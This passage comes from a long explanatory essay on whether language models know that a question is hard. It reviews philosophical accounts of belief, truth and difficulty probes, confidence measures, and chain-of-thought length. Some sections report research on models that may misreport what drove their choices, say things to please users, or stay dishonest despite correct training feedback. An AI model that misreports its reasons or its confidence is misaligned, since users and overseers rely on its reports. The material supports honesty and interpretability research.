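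Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat on either view. A small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. For example, a model might call Problem 6 hard when the user introduces it as an olympiad problem and easy when the user calls it "a quick one". They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and says different things to please the user. The second reply needs independent evidence, such as an internal state that stays the same while the answers change, because otherwise it could excuse any inconsistency.

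David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute. As Millière and Buckner describe his proposal, researchers should look for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but lack some features of the human kind. A model might then have a state that registers Problem 6 as hard and affects its answer, without believing that the problem is hard as a pupil would. This seems sensible, since the practical questions concern what the state does, but it leaves open whether the state amounts to knowledge.

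Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein set out a stricter standard in 2024, which Millière and Buckner summarise as four conditions on a belief-like state. The state should be accurate. It should be coherent, so that a model that takes Problem 6 to be hard doesn't also take it to be easy. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works in different fields, such as number theory and chemistry. And the model should use it to produce its output.

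The demand for uniformity arose from the failure of earlier probes. Several teams had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and some people hoped these would work as lie detectors. In a paper that first appeared in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of statements like those used to train them, and the probes did worse than chance. A probe that responds to something like "simple statement of a familiar fact" will be right about "Paris is in France", but it may also accept "Paris is not in France". Such a probe would get most negations wrong, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth while leaving most of its wording the same.

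The result showed that those probes had not found a general representation of truth, but it left open whether the models had one. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued that they did. They found one direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones whether or not the statements contain "not", and another that points toward truth in affirmative statements but toward falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions. Their work answers the objection about negation for simple factual statements, but it does not settle whether the models meet the other requirements for belief. A probe for difficulty needs the same kind of test, using easy questions worded like hard ones and the reverse.

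### Reading confidence from the output

A researcher might measure a model's confidence from its output, without examining its activations. Three common methods are to ask the model how sure it is, to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, and to look up the probability the model gives to the answer's tokens. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that none of these methods reliably measures a credence, or degree of belief.

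When a model states its confidence, it generates the number like any other text, and a random draw may produce "70%" on one occasion and "90%" on another. Agreement between repeated answers depends partly on a setting called the temperature, which users can often change. If the model's usual probability for a token is p, sampling at temperature T makes it proportional to

p^(1/T).

In the earlier example, "No" has a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.2 as the reply to "Is 91 a prime number?" Among replies that begin with one of these words, 78% begin with "No" when T = 1. The share rises to 92% at T = 0.5 and falls to 65% at T = 2. The network's weights and the question are the same each time, so it would be strange to say that the model's confidence had changed.

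Using the original token probabilities avoids that problem but runs into what Keeling and Street call the bridging problem. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, but a token probability applies to a piece of text. The model could also express the same claim with "It isn't" or "91 = 7 × 13", and adding up the probabilities of every wording that means "no" is impractical. Even the total might not be a degree of belief, since a model might give "No" a high probability because short answers are common in quizzes.

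These objections show that a model's output is not the same thing as its confidence, but the output may still carry information about it. A thermometer in the sun gives the wrong air temperature but can still be useful to someone who knows it is in the sun. Researchers can keep the sampling temperature fixed and check whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They can also look for degrees of confidence inside the network. Shai and colleagues, in an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The transformers' activations came to encode probabilities for which hidden state the process was in, although training only rewarded predicting the sequence.

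### Two tests of belief in 2026

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each of a model's answers as a noisy measurement of belief and test whether the answers are consistent with each other. They used 500 cases in each of three fields. Models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, estimating how likely the event was in some and making a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

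Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they estimated the probability of "yes" from

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The probability of "yes" must therefore rise with z, though α and β can differ between prompts. This restriction matters, because without it a single number could encode any behaviour at all. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

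For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much harder to predict. A second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is a reason not to dismiss stated confidence altogether.

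The study also tested whether models act on their beliefs as instructed. Smolin and Wilder offered models a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If z is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when 2z − (1 − z) is above zero, or when z is above one third. Other prompts implied the same cut-off by telling models to act above a probability of one third, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest models came close to the cut-off each time, but weaker ones often bet only at higher probabilities. A person who dislikes risk might do the same, so this alone doesn't show that a model has no belief.

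Part of the belief seems to form during the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. A model's estimate of its chance of proving Problem 6 could also change after a page of work, so the model may not hold a single belief across all its conversations.

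Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. On the interpretationist view, however, their results are good evidence that the strongest models have some beliefs about patients, players and experiments. A model can believe that a patient has a 50% chance of kidney disease without believing that the question is hard. "How likely is a fair coin to land heads?" also has the answer 50%, and it is an easy question. To use this method to test whether a model knows that a question is hard, the hidden number would have to stand for the chance that the model's own answer is right.

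Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, came closer to testing self-knowledge, because they asked models what had driven their choices. In one version, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Freedman and Toni fitted a simple formula to its earlier choices:

logit P(choose A) = β₀ + sum of (weight of each attribute × A's advantage on it).

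Suppose one model's choices imply a weight of 2 for efficacy and 1.2 for safety. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and two levels worse on safety, with the rest equal, efficacy contributes 2 in favour of A and safety contributes 2.4 in favour of B. Leaving β₀ aside, the formula predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

Across several subjects and eight versions of fairly small models, the formula predicted 80.4% of new choices. But the models named the attribute that mattered most according to the formula only 61.0% of the time, compared with about a quarter if they had picked one of the four at random. Mismatches were more common when two attributes mattered almost equally (42% of cases) than when one clearly dominated (11%).

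The formula could be wrong about the reason for a choice, so Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which it picked a different attribute from the one the model named, and deleted the evidence for one attribute at a time. Deleting the formula's pick changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while deleting the attribute the model named changed it in only 36.0%. In these cases, an outsider could learn more about what drove the model's choices from a record of them than from the model's own report. Freedman and Toni conclude that models have at most a "weak, decision-local" form of belief, with limited verbal access to what drives their decisions.

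The two studies are compatible. A model can have consistent views about kidney disease and still give a poor account of why it made a decision, as people often do. The studies also used different models, and Smolin and Wilder found the least coherence in the weaker ones. Freedman and Toni's result suggests that a model could take longer over Problem 6 for one reason and give the user another.

### Feedback and honest reports

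Developers could try to train a model to report difficulty honestly by rewarding it when its stated chances of being right match its results. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, a program answers questions about the weather from a set of measurements. Its developers can check its answers about rainfall, but they have no measurement of sunshine. Training may produce a program that reports its best guess about the sunshine, or one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If both behave identically throughout training, feedback can't favour one of them.

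The theorem rules out only certainty, so honest reports may still be the likely result. But it explains why good behaviour in training is not enough to show that a model reports its own state. One model might estimate its chance of solving a problem from its activations, while another predicts what an examiner would expect. On ordinary problems they would give similar numbers and earn similar rewards. They would give different numbers on a problem that looks routine but that they usually fail.

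### Why a true belief is not enough

Even if a chatbot correctly believes that Problem 6 is hard for it, it may not know this. A chatbot that called every problem hard would be right about this one only by luck. Nearly all philosophers agree that knowledge excludes this sort of luck, but they disagree about how to exclude it. Some require good reasons for the belief, and others require that it come from a reliable process.

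Reliability is the easier standard to test in a chatbot. A chatbot that calls every question hard fails it, but the result is less clear for one that judges difficulty by length. Such a chatbot might be right most of the time on ordinary exams, but it would call Problem 6 easy because the problem takes only a sentence or two to state. Whether its correct judgements about long questions count as knowledge depends on how wide a range of questions its method has to handle. Researchers also have to choose that range when they decide which questions to put in a test.

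İlker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed in 2024 that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they gain by using next-word prediction to carry out tasks. They contrast it with people's "worldly knowledge", which draws on structured mental models of things and their causes, though they allow that language models may recover some of that too. On this view, the large model has instrumental knowledge of the proof of Problem 6 because it can produce the proof on request. A model that reliably predicted its own failures could likewise have instrumental knowledge of difficulty.

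One objection is that this makes it too easy to count as knowing something, since a pocket calculator also carries out tasks. Some philosophers also doubt that language models respond to meaning at all. According to Millière and Buckner, Titus argues that sensitivity to statistical patterns explains the models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. If that is right, "knowledge" is a misleading word for what the models have. Yildirim and Paul's distinction is still useful, because it separates the ability to predict failure from an understanding of what makes a problem hard.

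A person can also know an answer without knowing that they know it. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who insists that he has never learned any English history, then correctly gives the year Elizabeth I died. He thinks he is guessing, but he learned the date years ago and has forgotten learning it. Radford argued that the man knows the date without knowing that he knows it. Others reply that he has the right answer stored in memory but doesn't know it, because he isn't confident enough to believe it. Small children are a less disputed example, since they know where their toys are before they have any concept of knowledge.

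The large model could be in much the same position. It proves Problem 6 in 97 of 100 attempts, so by the standard of reliability it knows the proof. If it also estimates its chance of success at 50% because people call the problem notoriously difficult, it doesn't know that it knows the proof. A user who believed the estimate would distrust a proof that is almost certainly correct.

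## How a question's difficulty shows in the network before the answer

Several teams have trained probes to predict how hard a question will be from activations recorded before the model writes its answer. If such a probe works, the network contained information about the question's difficulty before the model began to answer, so that information can't have come from an attempt that was going badly.

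### Recording activations and scoring difficulty

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, ran a typical version of this experiment with nearly 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics contest for secondary school pupils. They formatted each problem as a chat prompt, which ends with a few tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. They ran the network on this text and saved the activations for those last tokens. Attention can bring information from the whole problem to these tokens, where the network also computes the start of its answer.

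A token usually has thousands of activations, so a probe that gives each one a weight could fit a few hundred problems perfectly by luck. The training penalises large weights to make this less likely. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on 640 problems, used another 160 to choose the best layer and token, and tested the chosen probe on the remaining 2,975.

What the probe has to predict depends on whose difficulty the researchers mean. Scores for human difficulty come from item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams. In its simplest version, each pupil has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and

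P(pupil solves problem) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A pupil whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the pupil's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which pupils solved which problems. This method is fairer than counting the share of right answers, because a hard problem can have a high share if only strong pupils attempt it. In the AMC data, the difficulty scores run from 0 for the easiest problem to 1 for the hardest.

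For model difficulty, researchers let the model answer the same question K times and calculate its success rate,

ŝ = (1/K) × (number of right answers).

A model that gets 12 of 50 answers right has an estimated success rate of 12/50 = 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.06. With five answers, the standard error would be about 0.19, and the estimate could take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

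### Difficulty for people

In the broadest survey so far, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Lugoloobi and Russell probed 60 open models, 56 of them on a sample of 500 AMC problems. They compared the probe's ranking of the problems with the human ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.88, for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, and the lowest was 0.82. On problems from Codeforces, a programming contest, the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

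The 0.88 figure is slightly inflated, because Lugoloobi and Russell chose each model's best layer and token using the same scores they reported. The later study kept its test problems separate and still got 0.83 to 0.87.

Model size made little difference on the AMC problems. On the curve Lugoloobi and Russell fitted, a tenfold increase in size closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. One coding model with half a billion weights reached a correlation of 0.84. A probe can probably rank contest problems by how hard people find them even when the model can't solve them.

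The probes did worse on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where the best correlation was 0.58. GSM8K's difficulty scores are based on language models' results instead of people's, and Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. But the two sets also contain different problems, which could explain the gap. The GSM8K scores also come from other models, so they can't show whether a model registers its own chance of failure.

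### What the words alone give away

A probe may be reading something quite superficial. To check this, Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained a predictor that never sees the network's activations. It counts the words in each problem, gives more weight to rare ones, and predicts difficulty from the result. Their correlations on the AMC problems were:

| Model | Human difficulty, from activations | Human difficulty, from words | Own success, from activations | Own success, from words |
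|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion weights | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Most of the correlation with human difficulty can therefore be obtained from the words alone. This is probably because certain words indicate the topic, and a problem about logarithms tends to be harder than one about the price of apples. The problem's length isn't the reason, since length alone gives a correlation of only 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in rank that it accounts for, which for the larger Qwen model is about 52% from words and 76% from activations.

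The additional 24 points could come from anything the network computes from the words in context, such as the number of conditions in the problem. The gain may therefore reflect information about the problem rather than about the model.

Translation is another way to test whether probes only respond to vocabulary. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the AMC problems into 21 languages and trained probes at every layer. Probes on the later layers were more accurate within a language, while probes on the early layers worked better on languages they had not been trained on. A probe that relied on the words of one language would be little use in another, so the early layers must contain something more general. It might still be the topic, or the numbers and formulas, which look the same in most translations.

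Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tried to separate difficulty from these other properties statistically. They used DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems whose difficulty levels, they say, were assigned by people. In three models, their probes' predictions correlated with those levels at 0.82 to 0.87. After they adjusted for the prompt's length, its topic, and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, the correlation fell to 0.43 for a DeepSeek model, 0.29 for a Llama model and 0.10 for a Qwen model.

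The adjustment may be too severe, because if problems in one field really are harder than those in another, adjusting for topic removes some real difficulty along with the superficial clues. But the correlation fell so much, especially in the Qwen model, that we can learn little about what the probe has found from a raw correlation of 0.85. When Lee and colleagues applied the same probes to a different set of mathematics problems, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.47.

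### The model's own failures

In the table above, activations predict human difficulty better than they predict a model's own success, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. But their advantage over word counts is larger for the model's own success (0.15 to 0.19) than for human difficulty (0.09 to 0.15).

The gap between the two kinds of difficulty widens from 0.26 to 0.43 when GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is switched from its low reasoning setting to its high one. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's own chances of success harder to read from its activations, while difficulty for humans stays easy to read.

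Some of the drop in the probe's correlation may be due to the scores. The researchers estimated this model's success rate from only five answers per problem. With more reasoning, the share of AMC problems it got right by majority vote rose from 60% to 84%, so at the high setting many problems presumably tied at a perfect score, leaving fewer differences for a probe to detect. The correlation for word counts fell by almost the same amount as the probe's, from 0.42 to 0.25, although the words were the same at every setting. We would expect both drops if success itself had become harder to predict, even if the network still encoded difficulty in the same way.

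Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the majority of five answers would be right. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen question the model gets right higher than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one.

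That average is misleading because it gives 30 problems from the AIME, a harder contest, the same weight as 5,000 problems from a set called MATH. At the high setting, the model solved more than nine in ten of the AIME problems, so the AUROC there depends on a couple of failures. On MATH, AUROC stayed at about 0.85 at every setting. The AMC, which wasn't in the average, provides better evidence of a decline, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.69.

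The probe for a model's own success measures more than how hard humans find a question. At each reasoning setting, it predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on the AMC better than the human difficulty scores did. Word counts also predicted these failures to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69 at the low setting and 0.63 at the high one. On programming problems, word counts did slightly better than the probe for one DeepSeek model, at 0.83 against 0.81.

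### How the chance of success changes during an answer

A model's chance of success can change as it writes its answer. Suppose that in 20% of attempts it starts with a good idea and then succeeds 80% of the time, and that in the rest it starts badly and succeeds 10% of the time. Its success rate before the answer is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, but after the first step its chance is either 80% or 10%.

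Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, built a probe around this idea. They define the value V of a state, which is everything the model has read and written so far, by

V(state now) = γ × average of V(next state),

where γ is a fixed discount. When the answer ends, the value equals the reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With γ = 1, the value before the first token is simply the success rate. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the value from the activations at each token, so that its estimate at one token would match its estimate at the next, and its last estimate would match the reward. The probe therefore learns from every token of an answer, but once trained, it needs only the activations from the question.

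Zhu and colleagues tested the method on two models that handle both pictures and text, and counted a question as easy if the model got it right in all three attempts. AUROC was as high as 0.94 on MMBench, a varied set of questions about pictures, but only 0.67 on the school arithmetic in GSM8K. When the researchers asked the models to judge the difficulty, the judgements were mostly close to chance. So the activations contained information about difficulty that was missing from the models' stated judgements, at least with that prompt.

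Zhu and colleagues did not compare their probe with word counts. On a varied set like MMBench, a probe can do well by learning which kinds of question a model tends to fail, so the 0.94 figure may partly reflect the mix of questions.

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how the signal changed as the answer formed. Diffusion language models start from a blanked-out answer and fill it in over many rounds, so researchers can probe the whole answer at each stage. In the two models Chiu and Liu tested, AUROC on GSM8K rose from about 0.7 at the start to about 0.8 by the last of 128 rounds. On a task that required correctly formatted data, it started near 0.8 and rose only a little.

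Chiu and Liu found that a probe on an ordinary language model given the same prompts did about as well on most tasks, which they take as a sign that much of the early signal reflects how difficult the prompt is for any model. They also started five answers to each formatting question from different random seeds and used the probe to choose one after the first round. This did not improve the results, so although the early signal helped predict which questions would fail, it did not help identify which attempt at a question would succeed.

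### Trivia, sums and word problems

If a model registers its own chance of being right, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Their probe is even simpler than a regression. They average the activations for questions the model gets right, do the same for those it gets wrong, and use the difference between the averages as a direction:

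w = μ(right) − μ(wrong).

A new question's score is its position along w, measured from the midpoint between the averages. For example, if there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, w would be (2, 0) and the midpoint would be (2, 1). A question with activations (2.8, 5) would score 0.8, and its second activation would not affect the score.

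Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the direction using general trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to new subjects. They compared it with a predictor trained on the same trivia questions, using a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. This predictor is a stronger baseline than word counts, and it outperformed the direction on new trivia questions in five of the six models.

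The direction usually did better than the rival on other subjects too, so what it picks up isn't limited to the wording of trivia questions. For questions about which country a city is in, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the rival. It also did better on the birth years of notable people. The difference was greatest for simple sums like "What is 5 plus 2?", where the direction reached 0.78 to 0.86 and the rival reached at most 0.53.

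It did fail on the word problems in GSM8K, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. The authors conclude that the signal for recalling facts doesn't carry over to mathematical reasoning. However, probes trained on mathematics do work to some extent on these problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH and tested them on GSM8K, and AUROC was about 0.7 in six of seven cases. The activations evidently contain information about success on word problems too, but along a different direction.

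A likely reason is that a model either has a fact stored or doesn't when it finishes reading the question, and a short sum may be similar. Success on a word problem also depends on steps the model has not yet taken.

Some of the models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt told them to give an answer. These questions scored even lower on the direction than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could therefore represent confidence. They had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they calculated the averages, which would have lowered the scores somewhat anyway, but that can't fully explain why these questions scored lower than those with other wrong answers.

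### Known and unknown names

For questions about people and places, the signal may largely reflect something simpler, which is whether the model recognises the name. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues connect their result to research by Ferrando and colleagues (2025), who found features in small Gemma models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. These features affect whether the model declines to answer. If researchers strengthen the feature that marks a name as known, the model may invent facts about someone it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

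Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose addition they had examined. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says that it can't tell when asked the same about an invented person.

The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had suppressed the features for declining, and the model produced a plausible answer. An example from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looks much the same. Mistral 7B said that A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born in 1892 instead of 1882. The question had one of the highest scores of any that the model got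 wrong.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and decline to give a fact it has stored, if the question uses a form of the name that it doesn't connect with the fact. Asked for the birth year of "Victoria", described only as a member of a German royal family, Mistral replied that it didn't know, but this was reasonable because several people fit the description.

Models differ in which names they recognize, since a minor painter may appear in one model's training text but not in another's. But fame predicts much of whether a model recognizes a name. The right answers with the highest scores in Mistral were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which anyone could have guessed a language model would get right.

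### Pushing the model towards "easy"

To test whether a model uses the information that the probes detect, Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the direction their probe had found, from −3 (towards "easy") to +3 (towards "hard"). Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, most of all at −3. Steering towards "hard" generally made the model write more and get fewer medium and hard problems right, though steering by +1 helped with hard ones.

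One problem asks how many positive numbers there can be if they add up to 96, their squares to 144 and their cubes to 216. The answer is 64, because every number has to be 1.5. Without steering, the model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached its length limit. With steering at −3, it wrote a short solution with some computer code and gave the correct answer.

This doesn't show that the model relaxes when it represents a problem as easy. If the model was stuck in a loop, many other changes to its activations might also have ended the loop. Hao and Linzen guarded against this kind of explanation in their experiment on verbs by also steering along random directions. Lugoloobi and Russell report no such control, however, and they steered only one small model. Their direction might also represent things besides difficulty, such as a tendency to write code.

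They also followed the same model through reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 65% to 76%. The probe for human difficulty tended to be more accurate at the stages of training where the model did better, even after they allowed for the general improvement over time. This fits the idea that the model's performance depends on the signal the probe reads, but the evidence comes from a single training run, and the probe and the model could both have improved for some other reason.

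To find which parts of the network produce the signal, Lee and colleagues switched off all but one of the attention heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far that head alone moved the probe's estimate between easy and hard problems. Four heads responded mainly to easy problems and four others mainly to hard ones. Weakening the "easy" heads and strengthening the "hard" ones raised the probe's estimate for a level 3 problem from 2.7 to 3.8.

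But they had chosen those heads for their effect on this very probe, so the change was almost bound to happen. They therefore repeated the test with a new probe and new problems, and the result for Qwen did not replicate. The setting meant to lower the estimated difficulty lowered it by 0.135, while the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. The setting meant to raise the estimate lowered it slightly. In a DeepSeek model, changing the chosen heads moved the estimate in the intended direction both times, but changing other heads with similarly strong activations raised it even more. Lee and colleagues say the controls rule out a general effect of changing heads, but their figures for Qwen don't support that, and the evidence for special "difficulty heads" is weak.

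### Which kind of knowing the probes support

The probes support the claim that a model's activations carry information about how likely it is to fail, which is the most modest of the five things that "the model knows the question is hard" can mean. The evidence comes from open models, most of them small by current standards, and the information is incomplete. But in most tests the activations contain information that word counts don't, and for factual questions and simple sums this information carries over to new subjects.

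The probes don't yet show that a model represents how hard a question is for it in the fuller sense described earlier, which requires the model to use the information. It is also unclear whether training selected the signal for that purpose. In a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict success on MATH with an AUROC of 0.77 before any post-training, compared with 0.84 in the version trained to follow instructions. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, which never rewarded the model for judging its own ability.

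Privileged access also remains unproven. The strongest evidence for it is that the trivia direction did better on new subjects than a predictor that used only the question's text. But that predictor worked from a fixed summary of the question, and a second chatbot might do better. A fairer test would train one probe on a model's own activations and another on a different model's, have both predict the first model's failures, and focus on questions where the two models' abilities differ.

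The signal for human difficulty is stronger, but it doesn't necessarily show how hard a question is for the model. A probe would probably still classify Problem 6 as hard from the activations of the imagined large model that proves it in 97 of 100 attempts. That label would be accurate for the pupils who sat the contest in 1988 but not for the model.

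## Whether models work longer on harder questions

Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought for some questions than for others. A pupil who realises that a problem is hard will probably spend longer on it, and a user who waits two minutes for a reply may conclude that the chatbot has also found the question hard. Whether the user is right depends on what makes the model stop writing its chain of thought.

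### How a chain of thought ends

A chain of thought ends when the model writes a marker that closes it. In each forward pass, the network gives this marker a probability, as it does any other token, and the chain continues until the software picks the marker. If the probability were always 1 in 1,000, chains would average 1,000 tokens, and a lower probability would make them longer. But the probability changes with the text so far. Software can also end the chain by cutting it off at a maximum length or by inserting a cue to stop. *DyCon* (2026) describes a method called NoThinking that inserts such a cue.

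Reinforcement learning shapes the probability of stopping, even if nobody rewards length. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek explains how it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model R1. R1-Zero answered each question 16 times, and each answer earned a reward r for being correct and for following the required format. The training algorithm then gave each answer an "advantage",

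A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

and made answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0 (ignoring format). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. If the right answers are mostly the long ones, training makes the model less likely to stop early on such questions. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every answer has an advantage of 0, and the question has no direct effect on length. A right answer gets the same reward whether it has 50 tokens or 5,000, so the reward doesn't discourage unnecessary text on easy questions.

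R1-Zero's chains of thought grew steadily during training, while its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and its chains became much longer and its accuracy jumped. The finished R1 writes fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

### Tokens and response times

In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids, and compared the time people took with the number of tokens in the models' chains of thought (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer chains. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1 the correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 between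 types. A correlation of 0.57 means that chain length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's response times. The higher figure comes from only seven averages, one for each type.

Question length could explain some of this, because people take longer to read a longer question and a model may write more about it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) had people and models choose between possible explanations, and found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and people's response times. After the researchers adjusted for question length, the link between tokens and response times was still highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B.

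Hu and Wang used arithmetic to make a finer comparison. For example, 27 + 15 is as long as 21 + 15 but requires carrying a digit. They compared harder and easier sums in four such respects, for two models, with numbers written in digits and in words, and at three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of the 48 comparisons. That figure overstates the evidence, because the effort settings hardly changed the length of the models' reasoning on arithmetic, so each result is effectively counted three times. Some of the differences were also small enough to be chance. But GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more when a sum in digits required carrying. Carrying also slowed people down significantly on sums in digits, but not on sums in words.

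The similarity doesn't show that people and models solve problems in the same way. Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues, replying to critics, defended only the claim that people and models distribute effort similarly. The similarity also seems to depend on how a model is trained. A model trained to imitate another's chains of thought writes text that looks the same, but in earlier research that Hu and Wang cite, the correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

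The length of a model's reasoning may also reflect how familiar the problem is. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained transformers on records of A* searches through mazes, where the number of search steps gives an exact measure of difficulty. The length of the records the transformers wrote was related to that number mainly on mazes close to the training examples, and only loosely on unfamiliar types. Like the earlier results on mazes, this may not apply to commercial models. But sums and syllogisms are common in training text, so the match with human response times might be weaker on unusual questions.

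People and models also differ in when they persist. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, across 400 of the coloured-grid puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models produced longer chains of reasoning when they failed. Some people evidently gave up early, since they typically made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of people's failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

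A person who gives up on a question saves time for something else, but R1-Zero's reward didn't penalise extra tokens, which may be why models keep going. In Apple's puzzle experiments, though, models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed. Wang's data include only one answer per model for each puzzle, so they can be used to compare models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't, but not one model's good and bad attempts at the same puzzle. On a test of relational reasoning, results were mixed, and when Wang analysed the models separately, their successful attempts were longer than their failed ones.

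### Problems that are hard only for people

Human response times can't show whether a model works longer on questions that are hard for it or on questions that are hard for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's answers to AMC contest problems were longer on problems that people found harder and shorter on problems that the model solved more often. The link with human difficulty was stronger at higher reasoning settings, although the model solved most of the problems at the highest setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the model uses more tokens on problems people find hard, even when it can reliably solve them.

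This counts against treating length as a sign that the model knows its own limits. If length depended on the model's estimate of its chance of failing, the model would write little on problems it nearly always solves, even those people find hard.

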